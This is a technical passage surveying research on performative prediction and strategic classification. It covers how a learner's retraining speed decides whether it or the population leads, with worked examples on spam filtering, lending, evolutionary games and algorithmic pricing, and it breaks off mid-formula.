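Lemma 3.5 formalises the earlier reasoning about the weekly spammers. For any fixed number of epochs, as τ goes to infinity, people's total loss approaches the sum of R(μ, θ_BR(μ)) over the actions they took. This is the loss a leader faces, and people face it whether or not they behave sensibly.

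Theorem 3.6 also assumes that people behave sensibly, in the sense of A2. The average losses of both the people and the learner then approach their values at the population-led outcome.

A2 already contains much of this conclusion. When the learner has time to finish, its reaction θ_R(μ) is its best response, so under A2 people's average loss approaches the best a leader could get. The theorem adds that this result survives small errors in the learner's best response, and that people's actions and the learner's loss converge along with people's losses. With a reactive learner, the natural dynamics converge to the population-led outcome only if the population is anticipating, a condition that Zrnic and colleagues leave out when they summarise the result in their introduction. In the example, a naive population ends up at the Nash point, where its regret under A2 stays at 0.042 per epoch however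 fast the learner retrains.

The guarantee is also asymptotic in a particular order: τ goes to infinity first, and only then T. To see why, follow a population whose next action depends on everything that has happened so far. With a finite τ, the learner's first model is slightly off, so people's second action is slightly off, and the errors can build up from there. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people's next action changes continuously with the history. For any fixed number of epochs, a large enough τ then keeps all the errors small. But the τ required may grow with the number of epochs, and the theorem gives no bound on the error for any particular τ. The provider that retrains 84 times a week therefore gets no numerical guarantee from it. (For a slow learner, the paper does have a theorem with a constant τ.)

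The continuity assumption can also fail. Spammers who send whichever of two templates got more clicks last month can switch templates completely because of a tiny difference in clicks.

### Do people respond to the current model, or try to influence the next one?

A1 leaves out people who respond badly on purpose. A slow learner still learns from what people do, so someone who expects to deal with it for years may accept a worse result now to mislead it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a person who cares about future payoffs but discounts them.

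Their remedy is to delay the learner's use of what it observes. If a person's action can't affect the learner's behaviour for D rounds, the most that person can gain by misleading it is the discounted value of everything after the delay. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each round is worth 90% of the one before. With a delay of 66 rounds, the possible gain is below 0.01, so misleading the learner isn't worth a loss of 0.01 or more today. Slow retraining already provides some of this delay, at least for actions early in an epoch.

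For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues use the same derivative-free method and get regret of the same order, T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Foresight multiplies the bound by the fourth root of the person's effective horizon, a factor of about 1.8 for the discounting above. However, the learner has to know the discount rate to choose the delay. The researchers' methods for an unknown rate cover security games and pricing but not classification.

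Regret may be the wrong standard for people in these settings. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that different people can reach different sets of features, so there may be no fixed list of actions from which to define "the best action in hindsight". There can also be so many possible actions that a standard regret guarantee means little. In the paper's alternative model of learning agents, the learner can make an unlimited number of mistakes if agents keep tolerating inferior actions, even when some classifier would make none against people who best respond.

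### How would the learner know the population's clock?

Zrnic and colleagues suggest that large technology companies can estimate how quickly people adapt to a model by using the systems they already have for detecting changes in their data. This works only if the changes are reactions to the model. Email also changes because of holidays, elections and new products, and a provider that mistook all of these changes for spammers' reactions would think spammers adapt much faster than they do.

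*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models such a mixture. In each round, a share α of the data comes from a source that drifts independently of the model, and the rest reacts to the model. Both the stable and the optimal model can then move over time, so the learner has to track them. The unresponsive share makes ordinary retraining more stable, loosening the convergence theorem's condition from ε < γ/β to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share over time. If at least half the data never react, people in the other half can react up to twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. However, regret can grow with the total distance the stable model moves.

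Lee and Zrnic also analyse learners that perturb their models to measure how people react. If the loss after people react is convex in every round, regret relative to the moving optimal model is at most of order d√T(1 + V), where V is the total distance that model moves. Once V grows as fast as √T, the bound grows at least as fast as T. They let people react within each round, so they don't directly study the effect of waiting. But their result suggests that waiting has a drawback, because a learner that slows down to let people finish reacting gives the rest of the world more time to change between measurements.

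People don't all revise their behaviour on the same day, so the clock is a simplification. Liu and colleagues let each new observation depend on both the current model and the previous observation, so that the data drift towards their final distribution. Their learner uses all the data, including observations made while people are still adjusting, which a simple learner would discard. It gives more weight to later observations and lengthens the wait only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of epochs.

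Liu and colleagues don't need convexity, but they guarantee only a point where the loss is nearly flat. The number of observations needed to bring the squared slope below ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for a similar method on data that don't react. Reducing the squared slope tenfold takes about a thousand times as many observations, compared with a hundred times as many when the data don't react. If those observations come from real people who adapt gradually, the wait may be impractically long. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they know of no solution.

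A learner can reduce the number of experiments it needs by using what it already knows about its loss. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) relies on the fact that a learner usually knows its own loss function and lacks only people's reaction. The method calculates the direct term described in the previous section by evaluating the loss on the present population, and approximates the reaction term from small differences between nearby deployments. It needs no model of how people respond, which is useful when different groups respond in different ways.

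### One population or many people?

Representing the whole population by a single action μ makes the theory tractable. This simplification does little harm when the learner leads, because each person can respond separately to a fixed model. It matters much more for A2, which requires people to hold back together even though one spammer among thousands barely affects the next filter.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models credit lending without assuming a single action. Many lenders choose between a moderate and a strict threshold. Qualified applicants decide whether to spend money on improving their application, and unqualified ones decide whether to improve their qualifications or fake them. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average in its own group, so nobody chooses a strategy by anticipating how the other side will react.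 A parameter r sets how fast lenders adapt relative to applicants.

When this process has several possible resting points, the relative speed r can affect which one it reaches, but changing r doesn't move the points themselves. Couto and colleagues find that faster retraining can lead to states in which faking by unqualified applicants prevails. Speed gives neither side the lead in their model, unlike in Zrnic and colleagues' theorems.

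### What if both sides want to be the slower one?

So far only the learner has chosen its speed. Zrnic and colleagues observe that if people can choose theirs too, the two sides first play a "meta-game" in which they may compete over who leads. They don't compete in the numerical example, because both sides have a lower loss when the population leads, which happens when the learner updates quickly and people adapt slowly.

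Suppose each side would rather lead. If the learner retrains monthly, people do best by revising their behaviour less often than that, and the learner then wants to retrain even less often. If updating slowly has no downside, no pair of finite intervals is stable, because the faster side can always gain by becoming the slower one. In their discussion, Zrnic and colleagues suggest that this incentive might prevent any interaction at all, but they don't analyse the game.

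*A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) credits Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) with a foundational economic model in which players choose whether to act early or wait. In the 2026 paper's model, both players earn something while they wait, and a player may earn more once the rival has moved. Waiting also uses up a reserve that each player holds, which prevents endless delay. A spam filter's accuracy could play a similar role to that reserve. The filter becomes less useful with each week it goes without retraining, so at some point the provider would rather update than hold out for the lead.

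Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, solve a game in which two firms each choose in advance how fast their pricing algorithm will learn. Each algorithm then follows the slope of its own firm's current profit. In their main example, each firm earns 8 if both charge a high price and −1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and its rival earns −3. Each firm always does better with the low price, so both algorithms eventually reach it whatever their speeds. Speed still matters to the firms because they earn profits along the way.

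A firm gains 1 by undercutting when its rival's price is high and 2 when it is low. So when one algorithm cuts its price faster, the other has more to gain from cutting too, and the profitable period ends sooner. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. With a discount rate of 1 and algorithms that start out charging the high price 90% of the time, the two firms settle on about 0.48 each when both can choose. The equilibrium rate is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms, but the rate stays above zero as long as firms are at all impatient. If undercutting a high-price rival is at least as profitable as undercutting a low-price one, each firm always wants to be faster, and there is no equilibrium unless speed is capped.

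Impatience prevents a standstill in this game, but a firm gains only temporarily from being slow, because both firms eventually reach the low price. In strategic classification, the side that becomes the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the interaction lasts. A very patient learner and a very patient population might therefore keep their current choices for much longer, depending on what each loses by doing so.

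## Who is better off when the population leads?

In a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by following than by leading. Suppose spammers have two templates and the learner is a filter that can block only one of them. The learner's loss is 1 if the spam gets through and 0 if it doesn't. If the learner leads, the spammers see which template it blocks and send the other one, so the learner's loss is 1. If the spammers lead, the learner blocks whichever template they send, and its loss is 0.

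Zrnic and colleagues start from the general form of this result, which holds whenever R = −L:

max_μ min_θ L(μ, θ) ≤ min_θ max_μ L(μ, θ)

The left side is the learner's loss when it follows, and the right side is its loss when it leads. They are equal only if the game has a Nash point, and the template game has none unless the players randomise. The inequality holds because a learner that follows can still choose θ*, the model it would choose as leader. Its loss is then at most the loss from θ* under the population action that is worst for the learner, which is its loss as leader.

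Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, so this argument doesn't settle who should lead. Still, both sides in the numerical example do better when the population leads. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression when people face a limit on manipulation instead of a cost.

### Why people who expect retraining manipulate less

In their Proposition 4.1, people can shift their features by any amount up to a budget B without penalty. With one feature, a unit coefficient and no noise, the learner's loss is the same as in the numerical example, L = ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²]. The population's loss is R = −μθ, the negative of the average predicted score.

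When the budget B is 2 and the learner leads, people use their whole budget against any model with a positive weight, so μ = 2. The learner therefore minimises ½[(1 − θ)² + 4θ²], which gives θ = 0.2. If the population leads, it anticipates the learner's response, θ = 1/(1 + μ²), so its loss is −μ/(1 + μ²). This is lowest at μ = 1, half the available budget, and the learner responds with θ = 0.5.

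| Budget B | Leader | Shift μ | Weight θ | Learner's loss L | Population's loss R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learner | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Population | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | Learner | 10 | 0.01 | 0.495 | −0.099 |
| 10 | Population | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

People who take the model as given push the feature as far as they can, and the learner responds by giving it little weight. With a budget of 10, the weight is close to zero and people gain very little. People who expect retraining stop at 1, because a larger shift would lower the weight enough to reduce their gain. The feature stays informative, so the learner can rely on it and predict better.

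If the budget is 1 or less, people use all of it no matter who leads, and the two outcomes are identical. The general proposition allows noise and many features. Noise adds the same amount to the learner's loss in both outcomes, and the coefficients change the size of the gap between the outcomes but not its direction.

Unlike in the numerical example, the learner-led outcome here is also a Nash point. People shift by 2 whatever positive weight the learner chooses, so the learner can only choose its best response to that shift, which is a weight of 0.2. Leading therefore improves the population's outcome over the Nash point but not the learner's.

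### Logistic regression and the simulations

Proposition 4.2 covers logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a positive label. Only people whose true label is negative can shift their features, again up to a budget B. For any original data, neither side has a higher loss when the population leads than when the learning system leads.

The learner's half of the proof uses the same fallback argument as the zero-sum case. The shift that raises these people's scores most also hurts the classifier most, so the learner in effect faces an adversary. For the population's half, Zrnic and colleagues show that the learner-led outcome is again a Nash point, and a leader never does worse than at a Nash point.

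They then simulated both orders of play on 100 data points for 50,000 epochs. The slower side used the derivative-free method described earlier, and the faster side used gradient descent. In the runs with a budget, the faster side made 200 updates per epoch. When B was 2 and 10% or 50% of people had a positive label, both sides did clearly better if the population led. The gap disappeared in the long run when 90% of people had a positive label or when B was 1.

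In another set of runs, people had two features, and the cost of shifting them was ½λ‖μ‖², which matches the cost in the numerical example when λ = 1. The faster side made 100 updates per epoch. At λ = 1, both sides again did better when the population led. The gap was smaller at λ = 20 and disappeared with 90% positive labels.

These exceptions have a plausible common explanation. When few people can manipulate, their behaviour hardly changes the retrained model, so they have little reason to hold back. When the budget is small or shifting is difficult, people can't or won't shift far anyway.

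The logistic version also measures people's interests incompletely. Its measure, R = −μθ, counts only what the shift adds to the score and omits the contribution of the true feature, x₀θ. That contribution averages to zero in the linear version, but in the one-feature logistic simulations, the people who can shift have true features averaging −2. With B = 2, a full shift brings their average score to zero, while the smaller shift they choose as leaders leaves it negative. If they care about their average score, they do better when the learner leads. The claim that both sides gain is therefore better supported for the linear version than for these simulations.

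### Why fast lenders do worse

A fast learner fares worse in the lending model of Couto and colleagues, introduced in the previous section. Moderate lenders accept every qualified applicant but also accept unqualified applicants who fake. Strict lenders reject the fakers, but they accept only those qualified applicants who have paid to improve their application.

In the scenario used to test speed, 85% of applicants are qualified. A lender earns 20 from a good loan, loses 50 on a bad one and gets nothing from a rejection. Any applicant gains 50 from a loan, and pays 5 to improve or 1 to fake. The process has two stable states, and unqualified applicants fake in both. In the moderate state, the lender's average payoff per applicant is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. In the strict state, the lender makes only the good loans and earns 0.85 × 20 = 17.

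| | Moderate lenders, qualified applicants don't invest | Strict lenders, qualified applicants invest |
|---|---|---|
| Lender, per applicant | 9.5 | 17 |
| Qualified applicant | 50 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicant | 49 | −1 |

The share of starting points that lead to the moderate state rises from 30% when lenders and applicants adapt equally fast to 52% when lenders adapt five times as fast as applicants. If all other starting points lead to the strict state, this change lowers the lenders' payoff, averaged over starting points, from about 14.8 to 13.1 and raises the applicants' from about 41.6 to 44.2.

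The payoffs also show why speed matters. A strict lender earns nothing from qualified applicants who haven't invested. Once all unqualified applicants are faking, a moderate lender earns more than a strict one if fewer than 56% of qualified applicants invest. Qualified applicants benefit from investing only if more than 10% of lenders are strict. Fast lenders can become moderate before many applicants have learned to invest, and once fewer than 10% are strict, applicants have no reason to learn. Slow lenders may stay strict long enough for applicants to invest, which makes strictness profitable.

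In both Zrnic and colleagues' results and this model, a fast learner favours the population. The two lending states are also the two Stackelberg outcomes for these payoffs. If applicants could act together and anticipate the lenders' response, they would choose not to invest, and lenders would do best to be moderate. If lenders could commit first, they would be strict. So the results and the model differ on whether the learner gains when the population leads.

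The regression and the lending model probably disagree because people's effort affects the learner's information differently in each. In the regression, shifting makes the true outcome harder to predict, so the learner benefits when a leading population shifts less. In the lending model, investment by qualified applicants lets a strict lender tell them apart from fakers, so the lender loses when a leading population invests less. Couto and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they model many lenders instead of one decision-maker. But a single lender with these payoffs would also earn 17 by leading and 9.5 by following, so competition between lenders isn't necessary for the disagreement.

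In this version of the lending model, faking spreads whatever the lenders do, because it costs applicants less than improving and never leads to a worse decision. Lenders have much less to fear from applicants' choices if they can detect faking. Couto and colleagues tried a version in which moderate lenders detect it. With half of applicants qualified and a good loan worth 10, 96% of starting points led to moderate lending, honest improvement by unqualified applicants and no extra spending by qualified ones.

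### The Red King effect

Evolutionary biologists have found a similar advantage for slow adaptation. The *Red Queen* hypothesis says that species in an arms race, such as hosts and parasites, benefit from evolving quickly. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argue that evolving slowly can be better in a *mutualism*, where two species both gain from cooperating but may prefer different divisions of the gains. They write that a slowly evolving species bargains more effectively because it can't change quickly, which commits it to its threats. Neither species has to anticipate anything, because the fast one adjusts to the slow one before the slow one has changed much.

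*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes the game behind this result. Members of each species are either demanding or generous. When a demanding individual meets a generous one from the other species, the demanding one gets 2 and the generous one gets 1. Two demanding individuals get nothing, and two generous ones get k each. In the stable outcomes, one species is demanding and the other is generous.

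The slower species has the advantage only if k is above 1. Suppose half of each species is demanding at the start. If k = 1.5, being generous earns 1.25 on average and being demanding earns 1, so generosity spreads in both species. The faster species becomes mostly generous sooner, and members of the slower species then do better by being demanding. If k = 0.5, being generous earns 0.75 and being demanding still earns 1, so demanding behaviour spreads first. The faster species becomes mostly demanding sooner, and members of the slower species then do better by being generous.

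As in the lending model, speed affects which of the game's two stable outcomes the species reach, but not what those outcomes are. A slow side that doesn't anticipate the other side's response can therefore benefit from being slow, but only if the game has more than one stable outcome.

However, the effect may not last. Bergstrom and Lachmann's analysis assumes infinite populations without mutation, so each species stays at the first stable outcome it reaches. In Veller and colleagues' model, populations are finite, and mutation and chance occasionally move them from one outcome to the other. The long-run result then depends on how easily the species leave each outcome.

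Generation time then makes no difference if mutations are rare and the species are otherwise alike. The species with shorter generations more often moves the pair into a stable outcome, but it also more often moves the pair out again, and these effects cancel exactly. Differences in the strength of natural selection do matter, but their long-run effect is the reverse of their short-run effect. With k = 0.5, for example, the species under weaker selection does worse at first and better later.

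A learner's retraining frequency is more like generation time than selection strength, so this result is a reason to doubt that slow retraining gives a permanent advantage in such games. But in Veller and colleagues' calculations for populations of 50, the long run begins only after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. Under strong selection, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population may stay at the first outcome it reaches throughout any period of practical interest.

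But when one species' gain is the other's loss, as with the spam templates, Veller and colleagues find that faster evolution helps in the long run, whatever makes it faster. This fits the zero-sum result that following is never worse than leading. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) find that even among mutualisms, rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can switch the advantage between the slow species and the fast one.

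*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) applies the idea to people by modeling how senior and junior researchers settle on norms for ordering authors. In the model, when senior researchers are expected to contribute more, they lose more from a failed collaboration, which makes their strategies adapt faster and makes them more willing to give way. They end up with a norm that guarantees collaboration, but they may not get first-author credit they deserve.

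### Who bears the costs?

Some people can lose when the population leads, even if the population gains on average. In the regression example with B = 2, a person with true feature x₀ gets a score of 0.2(x₀ + 2) when the learner leads and 0.5(x₀ + 1) when the population leads. The second score is higher only if x₀ is above −⅓. If the feature has a normal distribution, about 37% of people get a lower score when the population leads. The learner then relies more on the feature, which hurts people whose true feature is low. If people are competing for a fixed number of places, a shift that everyone makes equally doesn't help anyone get one.

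Qualified people can also lose from measures meant to stop others from gaming the system. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the average minimum cost that people with a positive true outcome would have to incur for the classifier to accept them, whether or not they choose to. In the lending scenario, the social burden is 0 when lenders are moderate and 5 when they are strict.

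Milli and colleagues study an institution that accepts people whose likelihood of a positive outcome is above a threshold. They assume that larger increases in this likelihood are harder to achieve. Without manipulation, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. When people can manipulate, a leading institution raises the threshold to exclude people who could otherwise get in by manipulation. This gives the best accuracy after people respond, but it also imposes the highest social burden of any threshold worth considering, because an even higher one would increase the burden and reduce accuracy.

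Under slightly stronger assumptions, there is a range of Nash thresholds, with the learner-led threshold at the top. An institution at a lower Nash threshold gives up some accuracy but places a smaller burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues don't analyse the case in which the population leads, so their theorem doesn't establish that population leadership would give the lowest burden.

Milli and colleagues also consider how long people take to learn to game a system. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to exchange information about gaming Amazon's recommendation algorithm. If such knowledge spreads slowly, Milli and colleagues suggest, an institution could raise its threshold gradually towards the learner-led level. Qualified people would then not bear the full burden of a defence against manipulation that few people have yet learned.

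The burden can also be heavier for some groups than for others. If two groups have the same features but any given improvement costs one group twice as much, that group's burden is always twice as large, and the difference grows as the threshold rises. The difference also grows if qualified members of one group tend to have features that make them look less qualified, provided that costs meet a further condition.

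In 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues find that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If raising a score by one point is assumed to cost everyone the same, each increase in the lending threshold widens the gap in burden between the two groups, and widens it faster when the assumed cost is higher. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the size of the gap in burden depends on the assumed cost. Milli and colleagues add that this gap would be larger if raising a score cost Black borrowers more, which they consider plausible because of the wage gap.

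## How large must the difference in speed be?

A learner that measures its loss before people have finished reacting stops between the Nash point and the learner-led outcome, at a point that depends on how many updates people have made before the measurement.

Suppose people in the numerical example follow the slope of their own loss with step size η. Each update then closes a share η of the gap between their shift and their best response, and τ updates close a share c = 1 − (1 − η)^τ. A learner that tries slightly different weights and measures its loss after τ updates follows the slope

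direct term + c · reaction term

and stops where (1 + c)θ³ + θ = 1. With c = 0 this is the Nash point, and with c = 1 it is the learner-led outcome. The table takes η = 0.05. Its last column gives the learner's improvement over the Nash point, as a share of what it would gain by leading fully.

| Population updates per model update, τ | Share of reaction finished, c | Weight where the learner stops | Share of the gain from leading |
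|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.676 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.637 | 75% |
| 45 | 90% | 0.597 | 99.5% |
| 90 | 99% | 0.590 | almost 100% |

The difference in speed has no sharp threshold. The learner gets three quarters of the gain when people have finished less than half of their reaction, because small errors around the best weight barely increase the learner's loss.

### Is a fixed number of updates enough?

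The guarantee for slow learners in the earlier section on retraining frequency requires τ to go to infinity. In their Theorem 3.4, Zrnic and colleagues replace this with a constant τ, on the following conditions:

- People follow the slope of their loss with a constant step size η.
- They start each epoch from the action they had reached at the end of the last one.
- Their best response doesn't change too abruptly with the model.
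- Their loss has no flat spots except at its minimum. Formally, γ times the excess of R over its minimum is at most half the squared length of the slope, for some γ > 0. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it allows some losses that aren't convex.

The epoch must then satisfy

τ > log κ / log(1/(1 − γη)).

Here κ = β/γ, where β limits how fast the slope of people's loss can change with their action. In this theorem, β and γ describe people's loss, not the learner's. The step size η must be below 1/β, so γη must be below 1/κ.

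If κ = 10 and γη = 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.1, the threshold is 2.303/0.0513 = 44.9, so people need 45 updates per model update. Each update removes at least 5% of people's excess loss, so 45 updates reduce it to less than a tenth. The excess loss must fall by more than a factor of κ because the loss can curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, and a smaller reduction could leave people further from their best response than when they started.

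At 45 updates the guarantee only just applies. The bound on people's total distance from their best responses contains the factor 1/(1 − α), where α = √(κ(1 − γη)^τ). This factor is about 357 at τ = 45 and about 1.5 at τ = 90. The threshold can also be far higher than necessary. If people's loss is strongly convex, every update brings them closer to their best response. In the numerical example κ is 1, so the threshold is zero and the theorem holds even with a single update per epoch.

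The condition that people resume where they left off is essential. As the learner converges, its estimate of the best model changes less from one epoch to the next, so people who resume start each epoch closer to their best response. If they started over each time, they would begin every epoch about equally far from it, and a fixed number of updates would always leave the same fraction of that distance. Zrnic and colleagues note that the extra regret would then grow in proportion to the number of epochs, T. This can happen when new people replace the old ones, as when each year's college applicants start preparing from scratch. If people in the numerical example restart from a shift of zero and make 45 updates, the learner stops at a weight of about 0.618 instead of 0.597.

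The theorem as stated is too strong even for people who resume. The learner's random experiments of size δ keep the deployed model jumping after the estimate has stopped moving. The published proof includes the estimate's movement but omits these jumps. People always lag behind the latest jump by a distance proportional to δ. Because the learner divides its measured loss by δ, the error in its slope doesn't shrink as the experiments get smaller. The first row of the table is a counterexample. The theorem permits τ = 1, but the learner stops at 0.676 and has an avoidable loss in every epoch.

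Increasing τ slowly, with the logarithm of T, is enough to make the learner's regret again grow only as T^(3/4). For κ = 10, γη = 0.05 and 10,000 epochs, reducing κ(1 − γη)^τ to 1/√T takes about 135 updates per epoch. Liu and colleagues' rule for lengthening the wait, described earlier, has the same logarithmic form.

### Finite speed ratios in zero-sum games

In many machine-learning systems both sides update at every step, and only their step sizes differ. In that case, τ is the faster side's step size divided by the slower side's. In a zero-sum game, a naive slow side already follows the correct slope once the fast side has responded, so the remaining question is whether the pair stays near a Stackelberg equilibrium or drifts away.

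Earlier theory answered this for equal speeds and for a speed ratio going to infinity. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) covers the finite ratios in between. It proves that a resting point where the relevant second derivatives are not degenerate is stable at every ratio above some finite τ* if and only if the point is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower side leading.

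Suppose each side's action is a single number. Let p be the curvature of f in the slow side's action, and let q measure how sharply f curves downward in the fast side's action. Near a Stackelberg equilibrium, the pair is stable if p + τq > 0, where τ is the ratio of the fast side's speed to the slow side's. When p is negative, the slow side tends to move away from the equilibrium, and the fast side must respond quickly enough to bring it back, which requires τ to be greater than −p/q.

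In the earlier game f = 2xy − ½x² − ½y², p is −1 and q is 1, so the threshold is 1 and any speed advantage for the maximising side was enough. Replacing −½x² with −1.5x² leaves (0, 0) a Stackelberg equilibrium but raises the threshold to 3. No single ratio is safe for every game. For games with many variables, Fiez and Ratliff calculate the threshold τ* as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives of f.

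They also give an example with two variables per side in which the Stackelberg equilibrium repels the players at equal speeds but attracts them at any speed ratio above 2. In another, a resting point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium attracts the players at equal speeds but repels them at ratios above 2. Too small a difference in speed can therefore leave a process at a point that is neither kind of equilibrium. In zero-sum games, strict local Nash equilibria are safer because they are stable at every ratio.

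These are local results, and calculating τ* requires the derivatives at an equilibrium that the players may not yet have found.

### Learning from people who are still adapting

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model gradual adaptation through the data that the learner sees. In their framework, a *transition map* gives the next data distribution d′ as a function of the present distribution d and the deployed model θ:

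d′ = Tr(d; θ).

In one version, each round replaces a fixed share of the old distribution with the distribution people would eventually produce in response to θ. In another, several groups learn about new models at different speeds. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on.

A learner facing such people can keep each model in place until the data have almost settled, or it can retrain every round on data from people who are still adjusting. Brown and colleagues prove that both approaches reach a stable model if the data don't depend too strongly on the past or on the model. Their bound on the number of rounds needed to come within a distance δ of the stable model and its data distribution is better for retraining every round, at order log(1/δ), than for waiting, at order log²(1/δ).

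They also simulated loan applicants in three groups of 18,357 people. Retraining every round took less time to converge in every setting they tried. Waiting three rounds between retrainings needed fewer retrainings to converge when people's ability to manipulate was low or moderate. Waiting was only slightly fairer to the group that gets information last. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the learner retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

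All these learners are naive and are heading for a stable model, so they don't need people to finish reacting. A learner designed to lead does need this, unless it can correct for the unfinished part. Suppose people close 5% of the gap per update, and this rate is known. The learner raises its weight from 0.68 to 0.73, and the shift rises from 0.68 to 0.6825. Dividing that rise of 0.0025 by the 5% rate gives the eventual rise, 0.05, after a single update. The division also multiplies any measurement error by 20, so the learner saves time but needs much better data.

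A more ambitious approach is to forecast the whole path. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a video platform that wants to predict how creators would move between content categories under a new reward rule. The method separates the gain from moving, which depends on the rewards, from the difficulty of moving, which is assumed to stay the same under every rule. It estimates the difficulty from past movements and combines it with the new rewards. The paper reports good forecasts in simulated games and on YouTube Trending data from several countries.

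The error bounds cover only one time step ahead and hold only if past rules varied rewards in the relevant directions. A platform that has only shifted rewards between music and gaming has little basis for predicting the effect of a bonus for news. Creators in the model respond only to current rewards, so the method wouldn't capture creators who hold back to influence the next rule.

Forecasting is simpler if people react to only a few properties of the model. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), groups of users grow or shrink according to how accurate the model is for each group. A learner would then need to track only one accuracy figure per group instead of every detail of the classifier.

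Long memories make the learner's task harder. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* analyses people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each classifier gets 90% of the weight of the one after it, people's memory reaches back roughly ten rounds, and the learner's worst-case number of mistakes can be about ten times as high as when people see the current classifier.

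### Greedy and lazy deployment

Even if people react fully to every new model, a learner still has to decide how much to learn before it deploys the next one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two policies. Under *greedy deployment*, the learner updates its model after each data point and deploys the result immediately. Under *lazy deployment*, it makes many updates on data from people responding to the same deployed model before it deploys a new one.

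Greedy and lazy deployment reach the same stable model when reactions are weak enough for the standard convergence guarantee, so the choice between them affects how many deployments and how much data are needed to get there. Greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ deployments and 1/δ data points to bring the expected squared distance from the stable model down to δ. If a lazy learner collects data in batches that grow as k^α, where k counts deployments, it needs only about (1/δ)^(1/α) deployments. With α = 2 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 100 deployments instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The lazy learner needs more data, although the extra amount can be made small.

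Greedy deployment works better when people react weakly, because the data hardly change from one model to the next. When they react strongly, each small greedy step makes little progress towards the stable model, and lazy deployment works better. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found this pattern in a simple estimation problem and in simulated credit scoring, including a case where reactions were far too strong for their guarantees to hold.

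A lazy learner may adjust its model thousands of times between deployments, but people can respond only to the models it releases. The unreleased adjustments therefore don't count toward the learner's speed in determining who leads.

### What happens at comparable speeds?

If each side in the numerical example uses gradient descent on its own objective with small steps, the Nash point is stable at every speed ratio. The ratio matters more in games with several stable outcomes, such as the lending model of Couto and colleagues.

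With full retraining, by contrast, a large gap in speed can itself cause cycling. Suppose shifting the feature costs a quarter as much as before, so that R = ⅛μ² − μθ and people's best response is 4θ. If people react fully before each retraining, the next weight is 1/(1 + 16θ²), and weights starting from θ = 1 eventually alternate between about 0.933 and 0.067. If people move only halfway to their best response before each retraining, the weights go from 1 to 0.2, 0.338 and 0.346, then settle at the Nash value of 0.345. The swings shrink because people who adapt gradually average over recent models. The Nash point is stable as long as people close less than about 87% of the gap to their best response each time.

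Gradual reactions can also start out harmless and build up. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome moves by ε in the first round for each unit change in the prediction. Because part of each round's outcome carries over to the next, the outcome eventually moves by ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.6, people's first reaction is 0.6 times the change in the prediction, but their full reaction is 1.5 times that change. Retraining every round then makes each change in the model 1.2 times as large as the last.

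Brown and colleagues also note that some populations never settle, even if the learner keeps the same model. The data may alternate between two distributions indefinitely. In that case, no difference in speed is large enough, because the population never finishes reacting, however long the learner waits.

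## Can the faster side lead after all?

So far, the faster side has always best responded to the slower side's last move. The slower side can lead because it can count on that response. But the faster side could follow a different rule, a possibility economists have studied most closely in retail pricing.

### Unequal speeds in online prices

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers changed prices at all hours, one only in the early morning, and two mostly just after midnight on Sundays.

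The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times over the next three days than it did in weeks when the weekly retailer left the price alone, an increase of 13%.

Slower retailers also charged more. For identical products at the same time, the daily retailer's prices were about 10% higher than the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices were 28% and 33% higher. Brown and MacKay compared different pack sizes to estimate shipping and distribution costs, and concluded that these costs were not the main reason for the price differences. They acknowledge that differences in demand could explain part of the gap.

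In their model, the slower firm sets a price p₁ once per period, and the faster firm can then change its own price p₂. If a share α of the period's sales comes after the faster firm has reacted, the slower firm maximises

(1 − α) · π₁(p₁, p₂) + α · π₁(p₁, r₂(p₁)),

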